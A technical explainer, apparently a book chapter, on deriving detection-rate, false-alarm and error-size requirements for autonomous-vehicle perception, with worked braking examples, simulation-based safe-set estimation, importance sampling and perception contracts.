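A slower car can use a less accurate detector because it gets more frames before it has to brake. Engineers who can't reach a required detection rate can therefore lower the car's speed instead. They can also change how many detector reports the controller waits for, or how hard it brakes after the first one. These choices affect travel time and the number of needless stops as well as the required detection rate.

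### Speed and the required detection rate

Suppose a car can detect a pedestrian from 40 metres, brakes at 6 m/s² and processes ten frames a second. It brakes on the first report of a pedestrian and must stop in time on 99.9% of approaches. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), it needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. That leaves 21.25 metres, and the car covers 1.5 metres per frame, so the detector has 14 frames to report the pedestrian before the car must brake. If misses are independent, the earlier formula gives a minimum detection rate of 1 − 0.001^(1/14), or 39%, per frame.

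| Speed | Braking distance | Frames before the last braking point | Minimum detection rate | Needless stops at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 31 | 20% | 27% |
| 15 m/s | 18.8 m | 14 | 39% | 13% |
| 18 m/s | 27.0 m | 7 | 63% | 7% |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 3 | 90% | 3% |
| 21 m/s | 36.8 m | 1 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 22 m/s | 40.3 m | 0 | No detector is good enough | – |

The required detection rate rises steeply near the top of the speed range. Increasing speed from 20 to 21 m/s cuts the allowed miss rate from 10% to 0.1%. Above about 21.9 m/s (79 km/h), the braking distance exceeds 40 metres, so even a perfect detector would report the pedestrian too late.

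Detection range and reaction time matter just as much. At 20 m/s, another 10 metres of range would give the detector eight frames instead of three and lower the required detection rate from 90% to 58%. A half-second delay between the report and the braking would leave only nine frames at 15 m/s, raising the required rate to 54%, and at 20 m/s the car could not stop in time.

The controller can also adjust the car's speed to the conditions. If fog cuts the range to 25 metres, the car at 15 m/s has four frames left and needs a detection rate of 82%. Slowing to just under 11 m/s restores the 14 frames, and 39% is enough again, provided the detector still achieves that rate in fog. A minimum detection rate should therefore come with a maximum speed for each range.

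### Counting the needless stops

Suppose the detector also reports a pedestrian in 1% of frames when the crosswalk is empty. If a single report triggers braking, the chance of a needless stop over 14 independent frames is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13%. Slowing down raises this chance, as the last column of the table shows.

The table also leaves out false alarms that occur after the last braking point. The car still receives frames there, and a false alarm makes it brake too late to stop before the crosswalk, so it may stop on the crosswalk. At 15 m/s, the car receives 26 frames over the full 40 metres, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

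### Setting the confidence threshold

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the software reports the object. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

As with a tracker, waiting for a second report reduces needless stops but requires a higher detection rate. Engineers can reach that rate with the same detector only by lowering the threshold, which brings back some of the false alarms, so they need to choose the threshold and the number of reports together.

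For illustration, suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve whether or not a pedestrian is present, and that a pedestrian raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, this detector finds pedestrians in 57% of frames. The next table instead sets the threshold so that the car just meets its 99.9% target:

| Speed | Reports needed to brake | Detection rate | False-alarm rate per frame | Needless stops |
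|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 1 | 39% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 15 m/s | 2 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 18 m/s | 1 | 63% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 18 m/s | 2 | 76% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 20 m/s | 1 | 90% | 11% | 30% |
| 20 m/s | 2 | 98% | 34% | 27% |

The detector and the probability of stopping for a pedestrian are the same in every row. At 15 m/s, waiting for a second report cuts needless stops by a factor of more than ten, even though it requires a lower threshold that doubles the false-alarm rate. At 20 m/s, waiting barely helps, because getting two reports in three frames requires a threshold so low that a third of empty frames produce a false alarm.

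For a car that passes 200 empty crosswalks a day at 15 m/s, stopping on a single report causes about seven needless stops a day, while requiring a second report reduces that to about two every three days. These figures assume that errors are independent. Requiring a second report does little to prevent stops when a false alarm persists.

### Precision and recall at the crosswalk

Badithela and colleagues examined the same trade-off with their Markov chain of a car approaching a crosswalk. They built a series of confusion matrices, each from a pair of values for pedestrian precision p and recall r. The detector recognises a real pedestrian with probability r, and when it misses one, it is equally likely to report another object or an empty crosswalk. It mistakes another object for a pedestrian with probability r(1/p − 1)/2, and reports a pedestrian at an empty crosswalk with the same probability.

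For example, at 60% recall and 95% precision, the detector mistakes another object for a pedestrian in 1.6% of frames. At 90% recall and 80% precision, it does so in 11%. Only the last report matters for the car with a maximum speed of 1, so moving from the first setting to the second would raise its chance of stopping for a pedestrian from 60% to 90%, and its chance of wrongly stopping for another object from 1.6% to 11%.

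Badithela and colleagues ran their sweep with a maximum speed of 5 and found the same conflict. Settings with higher recall and lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian and less likely to drive correctly past anything else. They conclude that maximising either recall or precision can't satisfy all the requirements. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, which repeats the sweep with a maximum speed of 6, adds that the right setting depends on the specification and the control logic.

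Part of the conflict comes from the controller. The car slows to speed 1 for an object, and a single false pedestrian report can then stop it. This made the car more likely to stop wrongly for another object than at an empty crosswalk. A controller that didn't slow down for litter bins would make fewer wrong stops with the same detector.

Precision is also awkward to use in a requirement because it depends on how common pedestrians are. The matrices in the sweep have the stated precision only if pedestrians, other objects and empty crosswalks are equally common. If pedestrians are present in 1% of frames, the precision of the 80% setting drops to about 7%, although the detector hasn't changed. A limit on false alarms per frame without pedestrians avoids this problem.

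### When needless braking causes crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, in May 2024. According to Claims Journal (2025), unexpected braking had led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, a category that includes motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. In March 2025 Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles, stating that the software may have "reacted over-cautiously" in some situations and wrongly anticipated a collision in others.

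The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) says the braking could be triggered by a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. In the first case, the car might brake hard in front of the approaching motorcyclist. Both are real road users, so detecting them would not count as a false alarm in a confusion matrix. The fault was probably in how the software predicted their movements or responded to them. A limit on the detector's false-alarm rate would not have prevented this braking, so the vehicle also needs a requirement that limits needless hard braking, whatever the cause.

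Ten weeks later, Zoox reported the opposite kind of defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stationary vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off.

Needless braking doesn't always lead to crashes. In June 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas without requiring any action. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA counted about 25,900 reported incidents and no collisions, and judged the demonstrated hazard low, though it did not rule out a defect (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which isn't possible in a driverless car.

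*Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers filed a complaint because automatic emergency braking had stopped their cars without warning, in one case from 100 km/h on a motorway. The case is still open, and France's transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

Hard braking is more dangerous than gentle braking because it gives the driver behind less room to react. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², the second needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the first car. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 7 metres and the cars do not collide.

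A controller can therefore brake gently after the first report and hard after the second. Braking gently also gives the detector more time to make the second report. A car at 20 m/s that receives its first report at 40 metres has 0.33 seconds before it must brake hard, enough for three more frames. If it brakes at 3 m/s² while it waits, it has 0.7 seconds, enough for seven. If no second report arrives, the car can carry on, having lost a little speed.

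### Training a detector for its controller

Engineers can also train the detector to avoid the errors that its controller handles worst. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a camera system that helps aircraft avoid each other.

They first estimated the risk of each possible error in each situation. Given the controller, they calculated the expected future cost of failing to detect the other aircraft at that moment, assuming later errors follow a rough statistical model. Because the finished detector may err differently, their method can also average only the worst outcomes, which gives a more cautious estimate.

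They used these risks in two ways. One was to add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × risk of the error,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. This pushes the detector's confidence up most where a detection would reduce the risk most, which works somewhat like a lower threshold in those situations. The other was to generate more training images of situations where an error matters, measured by the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error. A situation in which the aircraft will collide anyway gets a low weight, since a detection would not help. The highest weights go to situations with just enough time left to avoid a collision. For the car at the crosswalk, the equivalent is the last few frames before it must brake.

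Corso and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. The new loss alone made a slight difference, the new training images alone reduced near-collisions by 33%, and the two together reduced them by 37%. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better training data.

The method needs to count false alarms as a collision risk before anyone applies it to cars. Corso and colleagues count only misses, reasoning that false alarms affect an aircraft's efficiency and not its safety. When a car has traffic behind it, a false alarm can also cause a collision, and a detector trained only to avoid misses could report too many pedestrians who aren't there. The method also assumes that the perception system doesn't combine information over time, which excludes trackers. Corso and colleagues note that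 it provides no safety guarantee.

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly penalise needless braking. They put an image-based detector in a simulated car and score the car's driving on four rules: avoid collisions, keep enough distance, don't brake unnecessarily and keep making progress. The third rule penalises any deceleration while everything ahead in the lane is further away than the required distance plus a buffer.

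Ordinary training traces an error back through every calculation that produced it, which doesn't work through a simulator or a hand-written controller. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result. Fan and colleagues treated each detection as an action and scored wrong detections by the rule violations that followed. They compared detectors that they had trained for detection accuracy, for the driving rules, or for both. Lower scores are better:

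| Training goal | Collisions, clear weather | Collisions, fog | Needless braking, clear weather | Needless braking, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 42.8 | 303.6 | 1.98 | 2.4 |
| Driving rules | 25.1 | 47.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 45.7 | 86.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Training on the driving rules reduced both kinds of failure, with the biggest gain in fog, which was absent from the detectors' training data. Collisions still occurred, and in clear weather the detector trained for both goals did slightly worse on collisions than the one trained for accuracy alone. Fan and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

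The detector also became worse at finding some objects. In clear weather, training on the rules instead of accuracy raised the detector's accuracy from 54% to 84% for objects ahead in the same lane and moving in the same direction, but lowered it from 66% to 58% for all other objects. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is one of those other objects, so these rules would be a poor choice for the car at the crosswalk.

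Both methods tie the detector to one controller, so engineers who change the braking rate or the speed limit may have to retrain the detector.

### Choosing the detector and controller together

The car in the first table has the same satisfaction probability at 18 m/s with a 63% detection rate as at 20 m/s with a 90% rate. A company can pay for the better detector or accept journeys that take 11% longer. To choose well between them, the company needs to compare complete designs, an approach engineers call co-design.

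*CODEI* (2025) automates part of this comparison. For a given vehicle and task, it uses simulation to find what perception must detect. It then selects sensors, detection algorithms and mounting positions from a catalogue that together meet those requirements while minimising price, weight or power use. The catalogue's miss and false-alarm rates come from running existing algorithms on real sensor data. Optimising all of the robot's hardware and software together then lets engineers compare a demanding planner that needs expensive sensors with a simpler one that doesn't. But the result is only as reliable as the measured rates, which may not hold on roads other than those recorded.

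When the detector and controller already exist, engineers can put a correction between them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for adaptive cruise control. The software learns from data which true situations could have produced each perception estimate. If any of them could be unsafe, it gives the controller the riskiest one. For instance, if perception estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away but has often given that estimate when the true distance was 22, the controller acts as if the distance were 22.

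Miao and colleagues tested the correction in 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had behaved unsafely. It kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%, and increased travel time in the corrected scenarios by 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to gaps in what the software had learned. For example, if the true distance is 15 metres but the software's possible distances are all 22 metres or more, choosing the riskiest one still leaves the car too close.

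## Finding acceptable error rates by simulation

The controllers so far have been simple enough to describe with a formula or a small Markov chain. A real car's planner is too complicated for either, but engineers can run it in a simulator with detector errors at chosen rates and count how often the car fails. Repeating this for many combinations of error rates shows which ones are acceptable. The difficulty is that each combination may need thousands of runs.

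### The safe set

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, write the performance figures of a perception system as a vector η. For the crosswalk car, η might contain the detection rate and the false-alarm rate per frame. A simulated run with those figures either meets the system-level specification or fails, and P_fail(η) is the probability that it fails. The task is to find every η for which this probability is below a threshold γ:

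I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ}.

Engineers can estimate the safe set I using only the outcome of each simulation run, so they don't need to know how the controller works.

The most direct method is to test every point on a grid. Katz and colleagues first did this for a toy problem, in which a motor keeps a pendulum upright using camera-based estimates of its angle and speed of rotation. Here η contains the standard deviations of the errors in those two estimates. A run fails if the pendulum ever leans more than 45 degrees, and γ is 0.1. The grid has 21 values for each standard deviation, which makes 441 points, and each point is tested with 10,000 runs, for a total of 4.41 million runs.

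That many runs estimate a failure probability of 0.1 to within about 0.006. This precision is useful only near the edge of the safe set. A few dozen runs are enough to reject a grid point where the pendulum falls in 60% of runs.

### Choosing the next run

Katz and colleagues compare three methods that use the results so far to choose what to simulate next. All three accept a grid point as safe only when they estimate a greater than 95% probability that P_fail is below γ.

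A Gaussian process assumes that failure probability changes smoothly, so a result at one point is evidence about its neighbours. It gives every point, tested or not, an estimated failure probability μ and a standard deviation σ. A point is accepted if μ + 1.645σ is at most γ. For example, if γ is 0.1, a point with an estimate of 0.07 passes when the standard deviation is 0.01 but needs more evidence when it is 0.03. The method next simulates the point expected to enlarge the known safe set most. Its drawback is that every simulated point gets the same number of runs, whether it is borderline or clearly unacceptable.

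Threshold bandits take their name from slot machines. Each grid point is a machine, and one simulated run is one pull of its lever. The method assumes nothing about how neighbouring points are related. If all failure probabilities are equally plausible at the start, then after n runs without a failure the probability that P_fail is below γ is

1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ⁺¹.

For γ = 0.1, a point's probability of being safe passes 95% after 28 clean runs. The next run goes to the point with the highest score, which is its current probability of being safe plus a bonus that shrinks as the point accumulates runs. Accepted points get no further runs. This avoids fixed batches, but runs at one point don't affect the estimates for neighboring points.

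Smoothing bandits, the paper's new method, keep the single runs but also share results between neighbouring points. Each point receives a fraction of its neighbours' successes and failures that decreases with distance. For example, if a point has four neighbours with ten clean runs each and the fraction is 0.6, it starts with the equivalent of 24 clean runs and needs only four of its own.

On the pendulum, the methods compare as follows:

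| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4.41 million | Reference answer |
| Gaussian process | 5,000 | Most of the safe set, no unsafe points accepted |
| Threshold bandit | 5,000 | Most of the safe set, one unsafe point accepted |
| Smoothing bandit | 500 | Most of the safe set |
| Smoothing bandit | 2,000 | Two unsafe points accepted |

The 500 runs are about 0.011% of the grid's total. But sharing results between neighbouring points is risky where failure probability changes abruptly, because runs without failures at a safe point count as evidence about a much riskier point nearby. For the car that brakes on one report, with a 90% detection rate, raising the speed from 20 to 21 m/s raised the failure probability from 0.1% to 10%. Katz and colleagues therefore estimate a sharing distance separately for each point, based on how well its neighbours' results predict its own. Where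 failure probability changes quickly, this distance is short and the point relies mostly on its own runs.

### The aircraft test

The more realistic test used the camera-based aircraft system for which Corso and colleagues had trained detectors. Two of the three numbers in η define a straight line along which the probability of detection falls between 200 and 1,000 metres, for example from 90% to 50%. The third is the camera's horizontal field of view, which ranges from 30 to 100 degrees. Katz and colleagues based the lines on two of the detectors and kept them at or below the measured detection rates, so there were more near-collisions in the simulation than when using the detectors themselves.

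The grid had 21 × 21 × 8 = 3,528 points. Computing the reference answer took 10,000 simulated encounters per point, or about 35 million in total. The threshold γ was 0.3, meaning that up to 30% of encounters could end in a near mid-air collision.

Over five trials of each method, smoothing bandits with the estimated reach were the most efficient, and at least 95% of the points they accepted were truly safe. With batches of 100 runs, the Gaussian process's estimates were too noisy to classify points near the edge of the safe region, and it left out many safe points. Batches of 5,000 runs fixed this but made it much slower. The Gaussian process also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tuned its smoothness with a search that would be impractical on a larger problem.

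Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 are far too high for a car. By the bandit formula, a single point needs almost 3,000 runs without a failure when γ is 0.001, and about 3 million when γ is one in a million. Adding performance parameters also increases the number of simulations. The aircraft model has no parameter for how long misses persist, although persistence can matter more than the detection rate. Adding one with 21 possible values would raise the grid's total from 35 million encounters to 741 million.

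Engineers also have to turn a safe set into a requirement that a supplier can use. The set usually permits trade-offs, such as a lower detection rate far away in exchange for a higher one nearby. To state a separate minimum for each figure, engineers have to choose a box inside the set, which rules out some detectors that would have been good enough.

### A quotient with probabilities

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, avoid simulating every possible perception system. They measure how often the planner and controller fail after good and bad estimates, then solve for how often bad estimates may occur. This is a probabilistic version of the contract quotient, with the planner and controller as the known part. The sum over all scenario types and error levels must satisfy

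Σ P(failure | error, scenario) × P(error | scenario) × P(scenario) < α,

where α is the tolerated failure probability. Engineers estimate the first and last factors from data, which leaves a limit on the middle one.

Suppose that 20% of objects are near the car and 80% are far away, with these failure probabilities:

| Object | After a bad estimate | After a good estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.05 | 0.001 |
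| Far | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

Let q be the share of near objects with a bad estimate and r the share of far ones. For α = 0.003, the condition is

0.2 × [0.05q + 0.001(1 − q)] + 0.8 × [0.002r + 0.0005(1 − r)] < 0.003,

which simplifies to

0.0098q + 0.0012r < 0.0024.

The rate of bad estimates near the car, q, can be as high as 24% if all far estimates are good, and 12% if all of them are bad. Raising the near rate by one percentage point therefore increases the probability of failure about as much as raising the far rate by eight points. Even with perfect estimates, the car fails with probability 0.0006, so no perception system could meet a target below that.

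A single bad estimate of a near object adds 0.049 to the failure probability, 33 times as much as a single bad estimate of a far object. Far objects are four times as common, so the factor is only about eight when comparing error rates.

The calculation treats 0.05 as a property of the planner, but the figure also depends on the kind of bad estimates the detector produces. If one detector's bad estimates last a single frame and another's last two seconds, the planner will fail more often with the second. Engineers who change detectors should measure the failure probabilities again, or use separate categories for short and long errors.

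### Results for driving and runways

In their driving study, Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a trajectory predictor instead of a detector. The predictor forecasts where the nearest road user will go and gives the forecast an uncertainty value from 0 to 1. Using 12,452 cases from nuScenes, they artificially varied this value and recorded how often the car's plan scored worse, by more than a set margin, than a plan based on the road user's actual movement.

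This study called a plan unsafe if it passed closer to someone than the comparison plan did, which is much milder than a collision. One planner kept further away from the other road user as uncertainty rose. Its plans became safer but scored worse on a broader measure that also counted reaching the goal and staying in lane. The requirement based on safety alone therefore allows the predictor to report high uncertainty often, while the requirement based on the broader measure allows it only rarely. When predictions were poor, this planner's unsafe plans were more common within 5 metres of the other road user than beyond, as in the worked example. When predictions were good, they were more common beyond 5 metres, because the planner did less to keep its distance from road users further away. A second planner gave more weight to staying in lane as uncertainty rose, and it mostly did best at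 middle values of uncertainty, around 0.5.

The runway system warns pilots of vehicles on the runway before landing. Its tracker uses the detector's confidence scores to estimate whether a vehicle is there. Deglurkar and colleagues looked for a limit on calibration error, the gap between the detector's confidence and how often it is right. The simplest tracker used each score as given, and its estimates worsened most sharply as calibration error grew. Two others used the average and spread of recent scores and tolerated more calibration error, so the limit can be looser for them. The data came from only 12 landing scenarios.

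On unaltered images, the best score-based tracker missed 20.4% of objects, compared with 21.7% for a tracker that ignored the scores, but it tolerated less change in brightness. When the researchers made the images brighter or darker, its miss rate stayed acceptable over 82% of the range tested, compared with 93% for the tracker that ignored the scores. They estimated these ranges with a Gaussian process, as in the safe set method.

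Both studies treat each decision separately, which Deglurkar and colleagues name as a limitation. When a car approaches a crosswalk, an early missed detection changes how fast the car is moving when later reports arrive, so the failure probabilities would have to come from simulations of the whole approach.

### Simulator fidelity

If the car fails less often in simulation than on the road, the estimated safe set is too large and the detector requirement too lenient. If it fails more often, engineers may reject good detectors or try to fix faults that exist only in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and the road. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as both image similarity and driving behaviour, and even these don't establish which differences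 change the outcome of a test.

Rendered images can change the outcome of a test. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same end-to-end driving system three times on a real route, three times in a standard simulator, and three times with simulated images reconstructed from real recordings. The system completed every real run and every run with reconstructed images, but failed all three runs in the standard simulator after covering about a fifth of the route. Reconstructed images clearly helped, but three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, so they are too few to support a target such as 0.001.

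Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. This is a reason to use a perception error model fitted to real recordings, although the simulated vehicle and traffic must still be realistic.

Teams that do use rendered images can check them against real ones. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares the results of fixed neural networks on KITTI frames and on synthetic copies made from the same camera positions. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares whole vehicles in settings that range from pure simulation to real driving. It notes that even a real vehicle in virtual surroundings doesn't encounter real sensor noise or changes in light.

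### Rare failures

Estimating a failure probability μ by counting failures in N runs gives a relative error of about 1/√(Nμ). In Innes and Ramamoorthy's example, measuring a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 1% takes 10 billion runs. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used about 800 million simulations over three weeks to collect between 1,000 and 1,900 failures in each of four intersection scenarios. Repeating that for 441 combinations of error rates would take 25 years on the same computers.

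Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by making failures more common and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses six independent frames in a row, and each miss has a probability of 10%. The crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the simulation raises the miss probability to 50%, one run in 64 ends in a crash. Each of these crashes counts as (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 of a crash, so the estimated crash probability is 0.000064/64, which is still one in a million. Ten thousand of these runs give about 156 crashes and an estimate accurate to around 8%, while the same number of ordinary runs would probably give no crashes.

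Choosing which errors to make more common is critical. In their emergency stop scenario, Innes and Ramamoorthy first set the detection rate to 50% at all distances. The car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but the resulting estimate was 33 orders of magnitude below their final one, because the real detector would almost never produce those sequences of misses. They then trained a sampler in ten rounds of 100 runs. It learned to keep the detection rate high at safe distances and lower it only as the cars came close together. With this sampler, the car crashed in 52 of 100 runs, and the sequences of misses were far more plausible. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs.

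Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's planner as another vehicle cut in front. They added random errors to that vehicle's position, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. This error level was a limit for a sensor to meet, not a measurement of a real one. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours. With 95% confidence, this result shows only that the truck collides in fewer than about 0.15% of runs.

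Two search methods did find collisions. One used reinforcement learning to choose errors that were harmful and likely. After training, it caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs, but such searches can settle on a single pattern of failure. The other repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, and found nine collisions in 300 runs. These collisions were more varied than the first method's and involved more likely errors. In five of the nine, the truck could still have avoided the collision by braking.

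Both methods deliberately choose dangerous errors, so the 95% and the nine in 300 aren't failure probabilities for the truck. The collisions show that a sensor within the limit can still cause a crash, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would. Warner and colleagues expect a sensor with smaller errors to be at least as safe. The errors they simulated were independent from one moment to the next, so this may not hold for a sensor whose errors persist.

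*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure that is valid with a limited number of runs. Its method learns which starting conditions tend to lead to failure and samples those more often. The driving example is braking under adaptive cruise control.

### Choosing and weighting scenarios

The same detection rate can be enough in one scenario and far too low in another. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulates crash-avoidance tests based on those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. In one test, the car detected a cyclist in 89% of frames and avoided every collision. In another, a wall hid the cyclist at first, and the car avoided only about a third of collisions.

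*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Hiding other vehicles from the controller multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2. Across all six types of error tested, an error probability of 1% or 5% made no statistically significant difference, while 10% multiplied the odds by 2.4 and 50% multiplied them by 8.5.

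The results don't show that a 5% error rate is acceptable. The confidence interval at 5% includes an increase of about half in the odds of a collision, and the car already collided in roughly 1% of crossings without the added errors. The effect also depended on which crossing car the errors involved. Hiding the first car, or reporting a phantom in its place, raised the odds sixfold, while the same errors with the third car cut them to a quarter. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 1.5 to 1.8 metres at every error probability, including 1%. Because this drop hardly varied with the error rate, something other than the errors may have caused part of it.

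Scenario frequencies can change the requirement as much as the planner's behaviour does. In the worked quotient, a perception system whose estimates are bad 20% of the time at both distances has a failure probability of 0.0028 and passes. If near objects make up 40% of objects instead of 20%, as they might in a dense city, the same system's failure probability is 0.0048 and it fails. The highest acceptable rate of bad estimates for both distances falls from 22% to 11%. Engineers who are unsure of the frequencies can calculate the limit for a range of plausible values and use the strictest.

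Simulation can also show where the detector needs to work. *CODEI* does this by recording the positions that a planner checks for obstacles while searching for a path. *CODEI* takes the highest acceptable miss and false-alarm rates as given, so engineers would still need a safe set or a similar calculation to choose those rates.

All these results apply to one planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared perception using less and more compute on 1,440 recorded driving situations. With a simple car-following planner, the extra compute changed the safety score in only five situations. With a more advanced planner, it improved the total safety score by 9.8% but worsened the score in 44% of the situations where the score changed. Better detection doesn't always make driving safer, so a detector that outperforms an accepted one may still fall outside the safe set.

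## Limits on position and speed errors

A detector that reports every obstacle can still cause a crash if it places one too far away. Its requirement must therefore limit the size of its errors as well as its miss rate. For a simple braking rule, engineers can work out the error limit by hand.

For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 18.75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². Its controller receives an estimate of the gap every 0.1 seconds and starts braking when the estimate is 21.75 metres or less, which is the braking distance plus a 3-metre margin. It then brakes until the car stops.

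Let e be the largest overestimate of the gap. If the controller decides not to brake, the estimate is above 21.75 metres, so the true gap is above 21.75 − e. The car covers another 1.5 metres before the next decision, and it must then still have 18.75 metres left:

21.75 − e − 1.5 ≥ 18.75, and therefore e ≤ 1.5.

The largest tolerable overestimate of the distance to an obstacle is the margin minus the distance the car covers between decisions. With the same margin, this limit falls to 1 metre at 20 m/s and to zero at 30 m/s. Underestimating the distance doesn't cause a collision with the obstacle, but it makes the car stop too early.

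Speed errors use up the same margin. If the obstacle is a car moving ahead at 15 m/s that can also brake at 6 m/s², the controller can assume that car needs 18.75 metres to stop. Overestimating its speed by 0.6 m/s adds about 1.5 metres to that distance and leaves no room for a position error, so engineers have to set the two limits together.

### Perception contracts

At most distances, the 1.5-metre limit is stricter than necessary. If the true gap is at least 20.25 metres, the car can safely wait for the next decision, so any estimate is acceptable. Below 20.25 metres, the car must brake now, so the estimate must not exceed 21.75 metres. The estimate can therefore be up to 1.5 metres too high when the true gap is just under 20.25 metres, and up to 3 metres too high when the gap is 18.75 metres.

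These two rules form a perception contract, which gives the set of acceptable estimates for each true state. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory. It starts from an invariant set, a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves if the controller receives true values. For the braking car, this set contains every state in which the gap is at least the braking distance.

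Let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract allows in true state x. Miao and colleagues state two conditions. The contract is correct if the controller, acting on any estimate in M(x), keeps the vehicle in the invariant set. The perception module conforms to the contract if its estimate is in M(x) for every state x in the invariant set, under all the weather and lighting conditions the contract covers.

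If both correctness and conformance hold, a vehicle that starts in the invariant set is still in it after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The proof also assumes that the vehicle model includes everything the real vehicle can do. Software can check correctness because it involves only the contract, the controller and that model. Conformance depends on camera images, and nobody can list every image a situation might produce, so engineers can only test it.

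### Learning a contract from images

The braking car's contract is short because the controller makes one decision from one number. For a controller that steers, the full set of safe estimates is usually too complicated to write down. Perceptor, a tool by Astorga and colleagues, learns a simpler contract that lies inside this set and covers the safe estimates seen in the data:

1. Engineers run the perception module on images with known true states, which gives pairs of true and estimated values.
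2. A solver labels a pair safe if the controller's response to the estimate keeps the vehicle in the invariant set. This must hold for every state that matches the true values, including every speed the model covers.
3. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that separates the safe pairs from the unsafe examples found so far. The tree is the proposed contract.
4. The solver searches for a pair that the tree allows but that would take the vehicle out of the invariant set.
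5. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it to the unsafe examples and builds a new tree. Otherwise, Perceptor accepts the contract.

The solver approximates trigonometric functions, so in some cases acceptance falls short of a full proof.

Astorga and colleagues tested Perceptor on a simulated electric car that follows a 4-metre lane at 2.5 to 3 m/s. LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings, estimates the car's distance d from the lane centre in metres and its heading error ψ in radians. The invariant requires that √(d² + ψ²) either stay below 1 or not grow from one step to the next. A car that starts within 1.2 metres and 15 degrees of the centre line therefore never gets more than about 1.23 metres from it.

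The exception below 1 is necessary because a car near the centre may drift outwards if a tiny perception error makes it appear to be on the wrong side of the line. Without this exception, the invariant would rule out even very accurate perception. The 3-metre margin serves the same purpose for the braking car.

The researchers divided the 24,144 training images into 40 regions by position and heading. In 30 regions, every estimate was safe, and Perceptor found a contract that covered them all. For the other ten regions, it found contracts that covered only safe estimates. The 30 safe regions took about five minutes each on average. An older method that bounds errors with simple shapes such as spheres was much faster, but it covered only about half of the safe estimates in the other ten regions.

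The researchers then simulated 800 new drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts classified 99.9% of estimates correctly in the 30 safe regions and 89% in the other ten. A correct contract never accepts an unsafe estimate, so the mistakes should nearly all be safe estimates that the contract rejected. The contracts do not make the car safe everywhere in its lane. When the car was near the edge and facing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove it off the road.

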